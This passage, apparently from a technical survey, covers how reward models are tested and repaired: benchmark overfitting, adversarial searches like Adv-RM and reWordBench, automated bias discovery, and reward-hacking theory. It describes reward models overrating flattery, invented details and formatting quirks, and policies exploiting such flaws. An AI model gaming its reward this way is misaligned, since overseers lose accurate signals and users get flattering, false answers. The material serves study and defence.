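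Malik and colleagues found a sign that outside developers had tuned their models to the first RewardBench. They trained many reward models themselves, and scores on the two versions matched more closely for these models than for outside ones. For example, Huang and colleagues list an outside model with 27 billion parameters that scores 95.0 on the first version, compared with 88.8 for an 8-billion-parameter model from Malik and colleagues. On the second version, the outside model scores 72.5 and the smaller model scores 72.8.

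One would expect this if developers had fitted the outside models to the first test, but it doesn't prove that they did. Malik and colleagues deliberately trained some of their own models on reversed preferences. If the comparison includes these models, their very low scores on both tests would make the two sets of scores match more closely. The outside models may also be better at the kinds of task that only the first version covers.

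Malik and colleagues planned to publish the prompts and answers in RewardBench 2, and once these are public, developers can tune their models to this benchmark too. A team choosing a reward model can guard against this by writing some pairs for its own task and keeping them private.

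## Searching for pairs that a reward model gets wrong

A test set covers only the faults that its builders thought of. Extra spaces between words, for example, often raise an answer's score with the reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, and few people would think to check for that. Researchers look for unexpected faults by editing existing pairs, training a language model to write bad answers that score well, and inventing behaviour for a robot or vehicle and asking a person about it. Since 2026 they have also had language models guess a reward model's biases.

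### Edits that should not change the ranking

The simplest search starts with pairs that people have already ranked. A program makes the same harmless change to both answers, such as adding typos, and the reward model scores them again. Nobody has to rank the new pair, because the better answer should still be better. If the reward model had the order right before the edit and has it wrong afterwards, the edit has exposed an error. (The edited racing lap was a different test, because there the edit should change the return.)

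In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 kinds of edit to the pairs in RewardBench and tested ten of that benchmark's top-scoring reward models on the edited pairs. Some edits add meaningless text, some imitate everyday noise such as typos and speech-recognition errors, and others apply only to code, maths or safety. Accuracy fell for both large and small models, often to below the 50% expected from random guessing. The conventional reward model with the highest accuracy on the original pairs lost its lead under 18 of the 28 edits.

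Every maths pair in RewardBench put the result in a box for the right solution and under a heading for the wrong one. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%, so part of the original score came from the format.

*UNMASK* (2026) searches for such shortcuts in the test pairs without using a reward model. In RewardBench 2's safety domain, an answer's odds of being the preferred one were 161 times higher if it contained an apologetic refusal. This is partly because right answers in that domain are supposed to refuse, but a reward model could also score well there by recognising apologies without understanding the requests.

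The weakness of this approach is that an edit may not be harmless. A language model that paraphrases an answer can lose a detail, and Wu and colleagues checked only a small sample by hand. Another of their edits adds comments that label each line of correct code "bad" and each line of faulty code "good". The programs still do the same thing, but a reader could reasonably give code a lower rating for misleading comments. The approach also still requires someone to think of the edits.

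### Training a language model to write bad answers that score well

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, leave the search to reinforcement learning. Their method, Adv-RM, needs a set of prompts, the reward model under attack (the target) and a second reward model. A language model, the generator, answers the prompts, and training pushes it towards answers that the target scores highly and the second model scores poorly. Both scores are on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the target scores an answer above its average for ordinary answers to the same prompt, the generator receives

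target's score − λ × second model's score

Any other answer earns less than this. The researchers tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ, so a low score from the second model counts far more than a high score from the target. With λ = 10, an answer that scores 1 with the target and -2 with the second model earns 21, while one that scores 3 with the target and 2 with the second model earns -17. The second answer may be good, and the two models may disagree only about how good it is. When the researchers weighted the models equally, the attack's success rate in a simulated test fell from 93% to 16%.

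Adv-RM then keeps only answers on which this weighted difference is at least 1.96 standard deviations above its average for ordinary answers. Each of these forms a pair with an ordinary answer that should rank above it but gets a lower score from the target.

To find out how many of these were real errors, four people compared 50 pairs for each method of attack without knowing which method had produced them. Two language models judged a larger set. The table gives the share of attacks that each judge confirmed:

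| Target reward model | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4, 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% |

An older attack that replaces words with synonyms succeeded 13% to 20% of the time, according to the human judges. Training a policy on the target reward model for too long succeeded only slightly more often (18% to 24%), because the policy's answers were often good apart from quirks such as excessive formatting.

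Each reward model had a different weakness. Skywork's model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, the 70B model to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the 340B model to answers without punctuation. Attacks on one model rarely worked on another.

### When disagreement replaces a human check

The search relies on the second reward model, rather than a person, to identify bad answers. Bukharin and colleagues tested how well this works in a simulation that treated another reward model's scores as the true quality. Disagreement was almost unrelated to quality among ordinary answers (a correlation of -0.05), but the correlation was -0.70 among the generator's answers, where disagreement was much larger. This suggests that disagreement is a useful sign of a bad answer only when it is extreme.

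The method also misses any bad answer that both reward models overrate. This is a serious gap, because reward models often have a common origin, as 16 of the top 20 on RewardBench did. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten open reward models and traced differences in the values they favour to the language models they were built on. Two reward models with the same base could easily share a bias, and the method would miss it because they would agree.

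The second model can also be the one that is wrong. People did not confirm about one in six of the supposed errors in the 70B model. Llama 405B confirmed far fewer of them than people did, though Bukharin and colleagues warn that a language model used as a judge may misjudge the same bad answers. A team that uses this search should have people check at least a sample of the pairs it finds.

In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) use the reward model as its own adversary, so they don't need a prepared list of suspected faults or large-scale relabelling.

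### Inventing behaviour in control tasks

For a car or a robot, the worst trajectories are too dangerous to try out. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, ask a person about invented ones before deploying any agent. Their method, ReQueST, begins with random exploration, which provides the data for a model that predicts what each action leads to. With this model it invents four kinds of trajectory:

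- one with the highest predicted reward, which may reveal bad behaviour that the reward model overrates
- one with the lowest, to check that the reward model has the right idea of danger
- one on which several copies of the reward model disagree most
- one unlike anything the person has labelled before.

The person labels every step as good, neutral or unsafe, the reward model learns from the labels, and the cycle repeats until the person is satisfied. An engineer could turn these labels into ranked test pairs by pairing a trajectory that enters an unsafe state with a safe one from the same starting point.

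A trajectory can be informative but too strange to judge, so ReQueST chooses the one that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J measures how well the trajectory τ serves one of the four purposes, p is its probability under the learned model of the environment, and λ sets how much realism counts.

In a navigation test, the agent started near its goal during training but next to a trap when deployed. Some methods collected feedback only on trajectories from the training environment. Those trajectories almost never reached the trap, so the reward models learned nothing about it and the deployed agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model identified every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one. The researchers designed this task so that unrealistic trajectories would help, but in a car-racing game, fully realistic ones worked best.

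In these experiments, a program that knew the true reward supplied the labels, so there were no mistaken labels or confused users. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) tried the method with real people, on a task of collecting objects in a 3D world. The agent behaved unsafely 3 to 20 times less often during training than one using conventional reinforcement learning. People spent 10 hours giving feedback for the reward model, but 160 hours exploring safely to provide data for the simulator. For a new task, the simulator may therefore take far more human effort than the labels.

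Invented trajectories can also help people understand a learned reward function. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) start with a trajectory from a policy trained on the reward. They then search for an alternative that branches off from it at some point, and show the person both versions with their average rewards. If driving straight on gets 4 and swerving gets 2, the reward function may be penalising the swerve. They search for pairs that differ greatly in reward but little in behaviour, and that are realistic, short and unlike earlier examples. They also favour alternatives that start at moments when the choice of action matters.

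The person then has to decide whether the ranking is wrong, which is harder for part of an episode than for a whole one.

Wehner and colleagues tested the explanations on a neural network, not on people. They trained it on 800 explanations and checked how well it predicted the rewards in new ones. The correlation was at most 0.60, for a single learned reward in a grid world where an agent rescues people from a fire. The pairs contain information about the reward function, but nobody has shown that a person could use them to find its errors.

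### Automated discovery of biases

A single bad answer does not show how common a fault is. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, search for general descriptions of faults instead. They start with prompts on one topic and answers from several language models. The reward model scores the answers, and a language model lists features that the high-scoring ones tend to share. Other language models then rewrite answers with and without each feature, changing as little else as possible. The strength of the bias is

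average of (score with the feature − score without it)

A feature counts as a bias if this average is positive and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which stands in for a human judge, usually prefers the version without it. The method keeps the most promising features, generates variations on them and repeats the process.

On Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the search covered 20 topics and produced 17 candidates, of which 10 held up on new prompts. The extra spaces were found by chance, after one of the sampled answers contained a typo and the language model proposed typos as a feature. Typos and repeated words lowered the score, but the next variation, extra spacing, raised it by 0.91 points on average.

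Other biases are more likely to affect users. When people asked for support for a conspiracy theory, answers that praised their vigilance as responsible scepticism scored higher. For questions about events that never happened, adding invented details raised the score by 2.52 points on average. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of that size means a 93% chance that a person would prefer the answer with invented details, but Claude preferred it only 16% of the time.

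Some biases depend on the topic. Lists raised scores by 2.30 points for how-to questions but made no difference on a broad mixture of prompts, so a general test set would not have shown the effect. (Lists often suit how-to questions, so this preference need not be an error.)

The results depend on the judge. One of the ten confirmed biases is toward suggesting a mental health professional to someone distressed by a conspiracy theory. Both Claude and the researchers' check counted this as undesirable, but many people would think it good advice. The search can also miss faults. When Wang and colleagues planted biases in a reward model, the first step found them most reliably when the relevant feature appeared in some, but not nearly all, of the sampled answers.

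*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes a reward model's preferences as a marking guide. One language model writes guides, another uses them to compare answers, and reinforcement learning favours guides that lead to the same choices as the reward model's scores. The guides for a reward model trained on ordinary users' preferences favoured a confident tone, acceptance of the user's premise, and concrete output "even if minor inaccuracies". Those for a model trained on experts' preferences put more weight on accuracy and directness. The guides for ordinary users matched the reward model on only about 76% of new pairs, so each line is a hypothesis to check with edited pairs.

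### Does a repair fix the kind of error or only the listed cases?

The usual repair is to add the pairs that the reward model got wrong to the training data, so the retest has to use other such pairs that the new model was not trained on.

Wu and colleagues trained a reward model on answers with human ratings and added a paraphrase of each answer. For an answer y with rating s and paraphrase y′, the loss is

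(R(y) − s)² + α(R(y) − R(y′))²

The first term fits the rating, and the second, with α = 10, penalises any difference between the scores of the answer and its paraphrase. The training used no other kind of edit, so the other edits served as a held-out test. The table compares this model with one trained in the standard way:

| RewardBench section | Points lost to other edits: standard | With paraphrase term | Accuracy on original pairs: standard | With paraphrase term |
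|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 15.9 | 8.3 | 93.6% | 90.5% |
| Chat Hard | 17.1 | 8.9 | 70.6% | 66.4% |
| Safety | 9.1 | 5.8 | 84.6% | 78.9% |
| Reasoning | 21.9 | 16.6 | 86.6% | 84.9% |

The repair clearly carried over to edits it had not covered. But the new model lost less accuracy partly because it started from a lower level. On the edited pairs, accuracy rose by only 3 to 4 points in three sections and fell by 2 in safety. The new model also chose somewhat better answers in best-of-64 sampling, where a language model judge preferred its choices to the standard model's in up to 59% of cases.

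Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of the pairs that Adv-RM found to the training data, retrained the reward model from scratch and trained a new generator to attack it. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Because each generator wrote new answers, the reward model had learned more than the added pairs. But every attack used the same method, so we can infer little about errors that a different search would find. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the pairs were too similar.

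Policies trained with the repaired model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as policies trained with a standard model. In the simulated setting, their best quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that quality took longer to decline. An ordinary test set would hardly have shown this benefit, since the RewardBench score rose only from 83.3 to 84.0. The procedure took three times as much computing as standard training.

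Other repairs start from a description of the bias. *RewardExplainer* (2026) used 50 pairs to derive six suspected biases, including preferences for padding and prestigious-sounding language. After further training on data aimed at such biases, three reward models did better on two separate bias benchmarks and kept most of their general accuracy. *BiasReducer* (2026) avoids retraining by adjusting only the last layer, which outputs the score. Language models trained with the adjusted reward models were less wordy and flattered users less.

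Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that some biases are much easier to remove than others. For length, they average the reward model's internal activations over long answers and over short ones, and the difference between the averages gives a direction p. They then remove that direction from the activations h of every answer:

h′ = h − (p · h)p

This reduced biases about length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of an answer, including on data unlike the examples used to define p. It did not work well for flattery or for a preference for particular language models' writing styles. Neither of these biases corresponds to a single direction.

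The same study shows that developers can overcorrect a bias. An older reward model favoured long solutions to maths problems. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to prevent this, favoured short solutions and sometimes scored a wrong answer above a correct but wordy one.

### When one bias replaces another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model with a Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty for length:

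reward = score − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

They compared no penalty (λ = 0) with two strengths, 4 and 8. The table gives the results for the two extremes:

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty made answers shorter, as intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they were before training, so the penalty caused the change. One likely reason is that hedging makes answers longer, and reward models already tend to score confident answers higher. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a team that checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have concluded that the fix worked.

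A check on existing answers can also mislead if it pools answers to different prompts. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published correction for length on five reward models. Across all prompts, the average strength of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the four leading models now gave lower scores to longer answers, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. Best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt, so only the second result affects what users get.

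They also prove that no score on a fixed set of answers, even one with perfect labels, can always distinguish a repair that works from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or overcorrects. This is because the outcome depends on which answers the policy moves towards, and those may not be in the set. None of the 30 published repair studies they surveyed reported enough to rule out these failures. They recommend using the repaired model for best-of-N or a short training run with at least two different starting models, and measuring the correctness, length, confidence and flattery of the resulting answers.

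## How much a finite set of pairs can establish

Despite the limit that Lamparth and colleagues proved, a handful of pairs can guarantee good behaviour under stronger assumptions about the reward and the agent. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) worked out when this is possible. They wanted a short list of test questions that a robot would pass if its reward leads to the right behaviour and fail otherwise.

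### Each pair rules out half the possible weights

In their best case, the reward is a weighted sum of features that the tester and the robot share, such as the kinds of terrain a robot crosses. The return is then a weighted sum as well:

G(τ) = w₁F₁(τ) + w₂F₂(τ) + …

F₁(τ) is the total amount of the first feature along the trajectory, with later amounts discounted, and w₁ is its weight. Only the weights are in doubt. If people prefer B to A, the reward passes when G(B) − G(A) > 0, which means

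w₁(F₁(B) − F₁(A)) + w₂(F₂(B) − F₂(A)) + … > 0

For a given pair, the differences in brackets are fixed numbers. Reversing the sign of every weight reverses the sign of the sum, so every set of weights that passes has an opposite that fails. Each pair therefore rules out half of the possible weights. Geometrically, the weights that pass fill the half-space on one side of a plane through the origin.

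Shi and Knox's method and EARS narrow down the weights in this way. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, a 2025 paper on a similar method, guarantees that the true reward is kept, but only if every human answer is correct, since a wrong answer makes the method keep the wrong half. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) warns against looking only at the average of the remaining weights. A single pair can make that average point exactly in the true direction while half of all the possible weights remain.

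A test doesn't have to narrow the weights to a single point, because doubling them all, like many other changes, leaves the best policy the same. Brown and colleagues therefore look for the region of rewards whose best policies are all best under the true reward too. Requiring this of all the best policies, rather than just one, excludes a reward of 0 everywhere, which makes every policy equally good and so includes both the right policy and every bad one among its best.

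To find weights that are certain to lie in this region, the tester compares a best action under the true reward with a worse one in each state, assuming the best policy is followed afterwards. Each comparison gives an inequality like the one above. If a robot's weights satisfy them all, none of its best policies includes a wrong action. Many of the inequalities are redundant, and linear programming can remove them. The tester can also use randomly generated pairs of trajectories, and the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the precision.

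### Two questions about an island

One of the examples in the paper is an island on a grid, with a reward of +50 for the goal, −1 for ground and −50 for water. The method produced two pairs, which are provably enough for that map. The first checks that the robot ranks reaching the goal above visiting more ground, and the second that it ranks ground above water. If the trajectories in each pair differ in only one cell, the inequalities are

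w_goal − w_ground > 0

w_ground − w_water > 0

| Goal | Ground | Water | First pair | Second pair | Best policy under these weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −1 | −50 | pass | pass | walk to the goal |
| 0 | 1 | −50 | fail | pass | stay on the ground forever |
| 50 | −1 | 0 | pass | fail | swim wherever possible |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | fail | fail | anything at all |

Three weights can come in six orders, and only goal > ground > water passes both tests. The two pairs therefore exclude five-sixths of the possible weights.

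These one-cell versions show the principle, but they are too weak to use. Adding 2 to each of the true weights gives 52, 1 and −48, which still pass. If the episode ends at the goal, a robot with these weights gets more reward by pacing the beach for 60 steps than by finishing. A first pair whose worse trajectory visits 60 ground cells would reject these weights, because it requires w_goal > 60w_ground, and 52 is less than 60. Weights of 50, −1 and −1.5 also pass the one-cell tests, but they favour crossing one cell of water over walking round it on three cells of ground. In a second example, with lava instead of water, one of the pairs compares an indirect safe route with a direct one through the lava.

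### A six-question driving test

On the island, the tester knows the true reward. Brown and colleagues also ran tests in a driving simulator, where the tester could only ask for preferences. A simulated person with a hidden reward function compared up to 100 pairs of trajectories. The researchers removed duplicates, near-ties and redundant pairs, then used the rest to test other reward functions. One of the tests with perfect accuracy had only six questions. Collecting more than 50 preferences improved accuracy very little.

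Perfect accuracy here means that the test correctly classified other rewards as aligned or misaligned, usually with about half of each. A reward counted as aligned if it agreed with the hidden reward on all the usable questions from the same questioning process, which produced more than 1,000. So six answers predicted the results of a much longer pair test, but nobody trained a policy to see how it would drive.

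A pilot study with real human preferences reached 72% accuracy, where guessing would get about 50%. The researchers supplied the preferences themselves, and 72% was the best result among several cut-offs for what counted as a close call. They also judged alignment differently, by checking whether one optimal trajectory for each reward seemed reasonable. They call this procedure "unjustified", because a reward can produce one reasonable drive and still be wrong in situations that the drive never reaches. The fall from 100% to 72% therefore can't be attributed to human error alone.

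More pairs can also make a test too strict. When the researchers added many randomly generated pairs, hardly any reward functions passed. Many of these pairs compared two poor trajectories, and a reward function can rank those wrongly and still have the correct optimal policy.

### Two environments instead of many pairs

A test designed for one environment may not be enough for another. Brown and colleagues prove that two specially built test environments can cover every environment with the same states and true reward, even if actions have different effects in each. The reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum of known features.

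The proof puts the lottery test for driving rewards into every state at once. First, rescale the rewards so that the worst state has 0 and the best has 1. In each of the other states, the robot can stay where it is forever or take a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. Suppose a state's true reward is 0.6 and the tester allows an error of 0.05. In the first environment, the gamble has a 55% chance of reaching the best state, and the robot should stay. In the second, the chance is 65%, and the robot should gamble. A robot that does both must have a reward between 0.55 and 0.65 for that state. (A robot whose reward is the same in every state could pass by luck.)

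An error of at most δ per step adds up to at most δ/(1 − γ) over an endless trajectory. The robot may overrate its own policy by that much and underrate the best one by as much again, so its policy falls short of the best by at most

2δ / (1 − γ)

With δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, that is 10 points out of a possible 100.

The theorem assumes an unusually powerful tester, who knows the true reward of every state, decides where every action leads, and sees the robot's entire policy, including its choices in states it would never visit. On a map with 10,000 states, the two queries together return almost 20,000 answers.

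### Features that no pair tests

The robot in these proofs also optimises its reward perfectly, an assumption that makes some serious errors in the reward harmless. CARLA's reward ranks a car that crashes halfway to its destination above one that stays parked, but it ranks a safe arrival above both. A car that could always arrive safely would therefore do so, and the error matters only because real cars sometimes crash.

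A reward function that is a weighted sum of features can still be a neural network. As Brown and colleagues point out, the network can learn the features, and its last layer can compute their weighted sum. But if that layer has 4,096 inputs, it has 4,096 weights, so a test with 1,000 pairs leaves at least 3,096 independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting any result.

The simplest case is a feature that is missing from every pair. Suppose the island also has birds' nests, and none of the test trajectories crosses one. The differences for goal, ground, water and nests are then (1, −1, 0, 0) for the first pair and (0, 1, −1, 0) for the second. The weight for nests is always multiplied by 0, so the reward passes whether it adds or subtracts 1,000 for trampling a nest.

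Including nests in the trajectories may not help. If both trajectories in a pair cross one nest, the difference in nest counts is still 0. If the worse trajectory always crosses one more nest and one more water cell than the better one, the test checks only the sum of the two weights. A large penalty for water can then hide a reward for trampling nests.

An engineer can find such gaps by writing out the feature differences for every pair and looking for a column of zeros or columns that always change together. This works only for features on the list. Brown and colleagues argue that assuming shared features is reasonable because robots can now detect when their features don't explain a person's answers and ask about what is missing. But a person's answers can reveal a missing feature only if that feature affects at least one answer.

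When a reward is optimised, a missing feature can do more harm than a random error. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that optimising a reward with only some of the features people care about can, under certain conditions, make the outcome arbitrarily bad. One condition is that each further improvement in one feature takes more away from the others.

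### What 300 passes show

Brown and colleagues show that even in a small world, a tester who can only watch a robot's actions can't reach certainty from any finite number of observations, because a robot that acts at random might happen to choose correctly every time. The tester can still bound the probability of being fooled, and the same approach works for a reward model whose features nobody can list.

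Suppose a reward misranks a share p of the pairs in some large collection. The chance that it passes n pairs drawn at random is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the error rate at which this chance is only 5%, solve

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If 300 random pairs all pass, the error rate on the collection they were drawn from is below about 1% with 95% confidence. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 pairs, and lowering it to one in a million takes 3 million.

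The 95% describes the test, not the particular reward that passed. A reward with an error rate above 1% has less than a 5% chance of passing all 300 pairs. But if an engineer tries 20 rewards that each have a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The engineer therefore has to choose a reward before drawing the pairs.

The uncertainty is larger when a reward model fails some pairs, as most do. The top model in RewardBench 2 scored 66.3% on 160 prompts about precise instructions. If those prompts were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points.

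A low overall error rate can also hide a rare type of pair that the reward always gets wrong. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) addresses this by sampling requirements as well as examples. A requirement for a reward model might be that it misranks no more than 5% of pairs about drug doses. The paper's theorem implies that an engineer could draw 600 requirements at random and test each on 35 new pairs, or 21,000 pairs in total. If the reward model meets the limit in every test, the engineer can be 95% confident that it exceeds the limit by more than 10 percentage points on at most 1% of all requirements. Drawing 300 requirements would be enough if every test caught a violation of that size, but 35 pairs may catch one only half the time, so the number is doubled.

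Rare situations can count as much as common ones under this scheme, but someone still has to choose the requirements to sample from. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could write them, but acknowledge that the agent might share blind spots with the model it is testing.

### Hand-picked pairs and new outcomes

The 3/n formula applies only when the pairs are drawn randomly and independently. Pairs that an engineer thinks up are not a random sample, so passing 300 of them shows only that the reward ranks those 300 correctly. Hand-picked pairs don't give an error rate, but they are still worth having because they can include crashes, which a random sample of ordinary driving might not contain.

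Near-copies cause a similar problem. Suppose 300 pairs consist of 100 variations on each of three randomly chosen situations, and the reward always ranks either all the variations on a situation correctly or all of them incorrectly. The engineer has in effect tested only three situations, and passing all three is compatible with an error rate of up to 63%.

Training changes which outcomes occur, so even a random sample of pairs soon stops being representative. If the trained policy makes no pair more than k times as common as it was in the test collection, the error rate can rise by at most a factor of k. After 300 passes and no failures, the upper bound on the error rate is therefore about k × 1%, which is uninformative once k reaches 100.

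For language models, k can easily be far larger. If training makes each token of a 500-token answer just 2% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 20,000 times as likely (1.02⁵⁰⁰). For an outcome that the original policy never produced, there is no bound. This is one way a reward with low test error can still train a policy with high regret. The finding that 12 trajectories rank rewards nearly as well as 1,200 has the same limit, because both sets came from the same agents.

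An engineer can draw new pairs from the trained policy's behaviour, and the formula then applies to that policy. If training continues, the engineer has to repeat the test.

### Why no list of pairs is complete

One could still hope for a list so thorough that any reward that passes is safe to optimise. Skalse and colleagues studied what such a reward would have to be like. They call a proxy reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that it ranks in the opposite order to the true reward:

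J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) but J_true(π) < J_true(π′)

Here J is a policy's average return. If no such policies exist, the proxy is unhackable, and raising the proxy return can never lower the true return. Ties are allowed, so an unhackable proxy may give the same return to two policies whose true returns differ.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves its main theorem for environments with finitely many states and actions, and for Markov rewards. Suppose the set of possible policies includes some policy along with every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. If neither the proxy nor the true reward scores all the policies equally, the proxy is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does.

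Their cleaning robot makes this easier to see. The robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, and each is truly worth 1 point. The proxy gives 1 point for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. If the robot makes fixed choices, it has eight policies, and the proxy never ranks two of them in the opposite order to the true reward. But suppose it can also toss a coin:

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
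|---|---|---|
| clean the attic half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| always clean the kitchen | 0 | 1 |

The proxy now ranks the worse policy higher. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't avoid the problem, because those sets also allow small changes in probability.

For a finite set of policies, there is a proxy that is unhackable without being constant or matching the true order exactly, provided the policies do not all lie on one line when each is plotted by how often it takes each action in each state. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds this condition, which was missing from the original theorem. With finitely many policies, a complete test is possible in principle. The cleaning robot's eight fixed policies make only 28 pairs, but with 20 rooms there would be about 550 billion.

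When policies can vary continuously, a finite list of clear preferences always leaves some room for error. Suppose the proxy is the reward from the driving example (10 for a safe arrival, 0 for parking and −50 for a crash), but the true return for a crash is −1,000. The proxy passes the plain pairs, but it prefers a lottery with a 90% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of crashing to parking, even though the lottery's true average is −91. If an engineer adds that lottery to the list and changes the proxy's crash reward to −100, the proxy will pass it but fail a lottery with a 95% chance of arriving. Each new lottery reduces the room for error, but eliminating it would require the exact ratio between the returns.

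This is compatible with the guarantees that Brown and colleagues prove, because those require only that the robot's best policy be good. The robot's reward can still rank worse policies in the wrong order.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their standard is arguably too strict. A reward counts as hackable even if the only reversals are between almost equally good policies, or are ones that training would never encounter. Training on a hackable reward may also still produce a good policy. They advise using learned rewards to train policies in a controlled setting, then checking the policies themselves before deployment.

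Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition of hackability, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. Only the comparison between these two policies matters, but the policy that maximises the proxy is usually unknown until someone has trained on the proxy.

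## Do test scores predict the trained policy?

Developers have to choose some reward model, and even a hackable one can train a good policy. A test score helps them choose if reward models with higher scores usually lead to better policies. To check this, researchers score a group of reward models on a test, use each one to improve the same language model, and correlate the test scores with the quality of the results.

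So far, test scores have predicted best-of-N results fairly well and the results of policy-gradient training poorly. There is also less evidence on policy-gradient training. For best-of-N, researchers can sample a set of answers once and use any number of reward models to select from them. Policy-gradient training needs at least one full run for each reward model, so most of those studies compare between nine and 17 reward models.

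### Best-of-N

Malik and colleagues compared 113 reward models. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences, wrote 16 answers to each prompt. The prompts came from seven standard evaluations of skills such as maths, coding and factual recall. For each prompt, the researchers graded the answer that each reward model scored highest. The correlation between the reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 and those answers' average grades was 0.87.

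Of the six domains in RewardBench 2, factuality was the best predictor. The maths domain predicted maths and coding results especially well. The focus and ties domains were weaker predictors, probably because none of the seven evaluations measures those skills directly.

A high correlation is expected here, since the reward model picks the best of four answers in the test and the best of 16 in the application. The choice of language model to write the answers also helped. Malik and colleagues first tried stronger writers, but too many of the 16 answers were then correct, and the choice of reward model made less difference. The figure of 0.87 therefore applies to a fairly weak writer whose answers vary a lot in quality.

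An earlier experiment used more artificial reward models but measured both uses. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same preferences after reversing a different share of the pairs for each. Every model took a turn as the true reward while the other nine served as imperfect versions of it, which gave 90 combinations. For each one, they calculated how much of the possible improvement a policy achieved:

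share = (J_true(π) − J_true(π₀)) / (J_true(π*) − J_true(π₀))

Here π₀ is the starting model, π is the policy optimised for the imperfect reward, and π* is the policy optimised the same way for the true reward. If π₀ averages 2 points, π averages 5 and π* averages 6, then π gains 3 points where π* gains 4. The share is therefore 3/4, and the remaining 1/4 measures policy regret.

With best-of-N, the rank correlation between accuracy on RewardBench and this share was 0.75. But reward models with similar accuracy could behave differently as N grew. The quality of the chosen answers hardly fell at any N when one of the ten models served as the true reward, but it eventually declined with almost every imperfect version when another did.

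### Policy-gradient training

Wen and colleagues also trained policies with PPO, and the rank correlation fell to 0.61. Even that may overstate how well test scores predict the trained policy, because their reward models differed mainly in how many random errors their training data contained. Real reward models also have systematic biases, which can differ between two models with the same accuracy. Chen, Zhu and colleagues raised a similar doubt the same year in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, whose subtitle refers to better reward models that "don't yield better language models".

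Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, again starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, and averaged the results over nine evaluations. The starting model scored 54.1. For comparison, a version trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model on ranked pairs without a separate reward model, scored 60.3. The 17 reward models fall into four groups:

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Policy after PPO | Best-of-16 |
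|---|---|---|---|
| Nine with the policy's base model and prompts | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Three deliberately bad ones, trained on reversed preferences | 6.1–41.4 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |
| Three with a different base model | 69.5–72.6 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |
| Two trained on different prompts | 65.8–67.1 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |

(The last two columns average different evaluations, so they are not comparable with each other.)

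The test identified the bad reward models but didn't help distinguish among the nine in the first row, because all nine produced policies about as good as the DPO baseline. The best policy, at 60.7, came from a reward model that scored only 55.5 on the test.

The third row is more troubling for anyone who picks reward models from a public ranking. Its three reward models had the highest test scores and the best best-of-16 results, yet PPO with them improved the policy by at most 2.3 points. The top reward model, which scored 72.6 on the test, produced a policy at 54.5, almost the same as the 54.2 from a reward model that scored 22.1. The base model for all three was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which descends from the same Llama model as the policy. A second setting for the penalty on moving away from the starting model did not close the gap.

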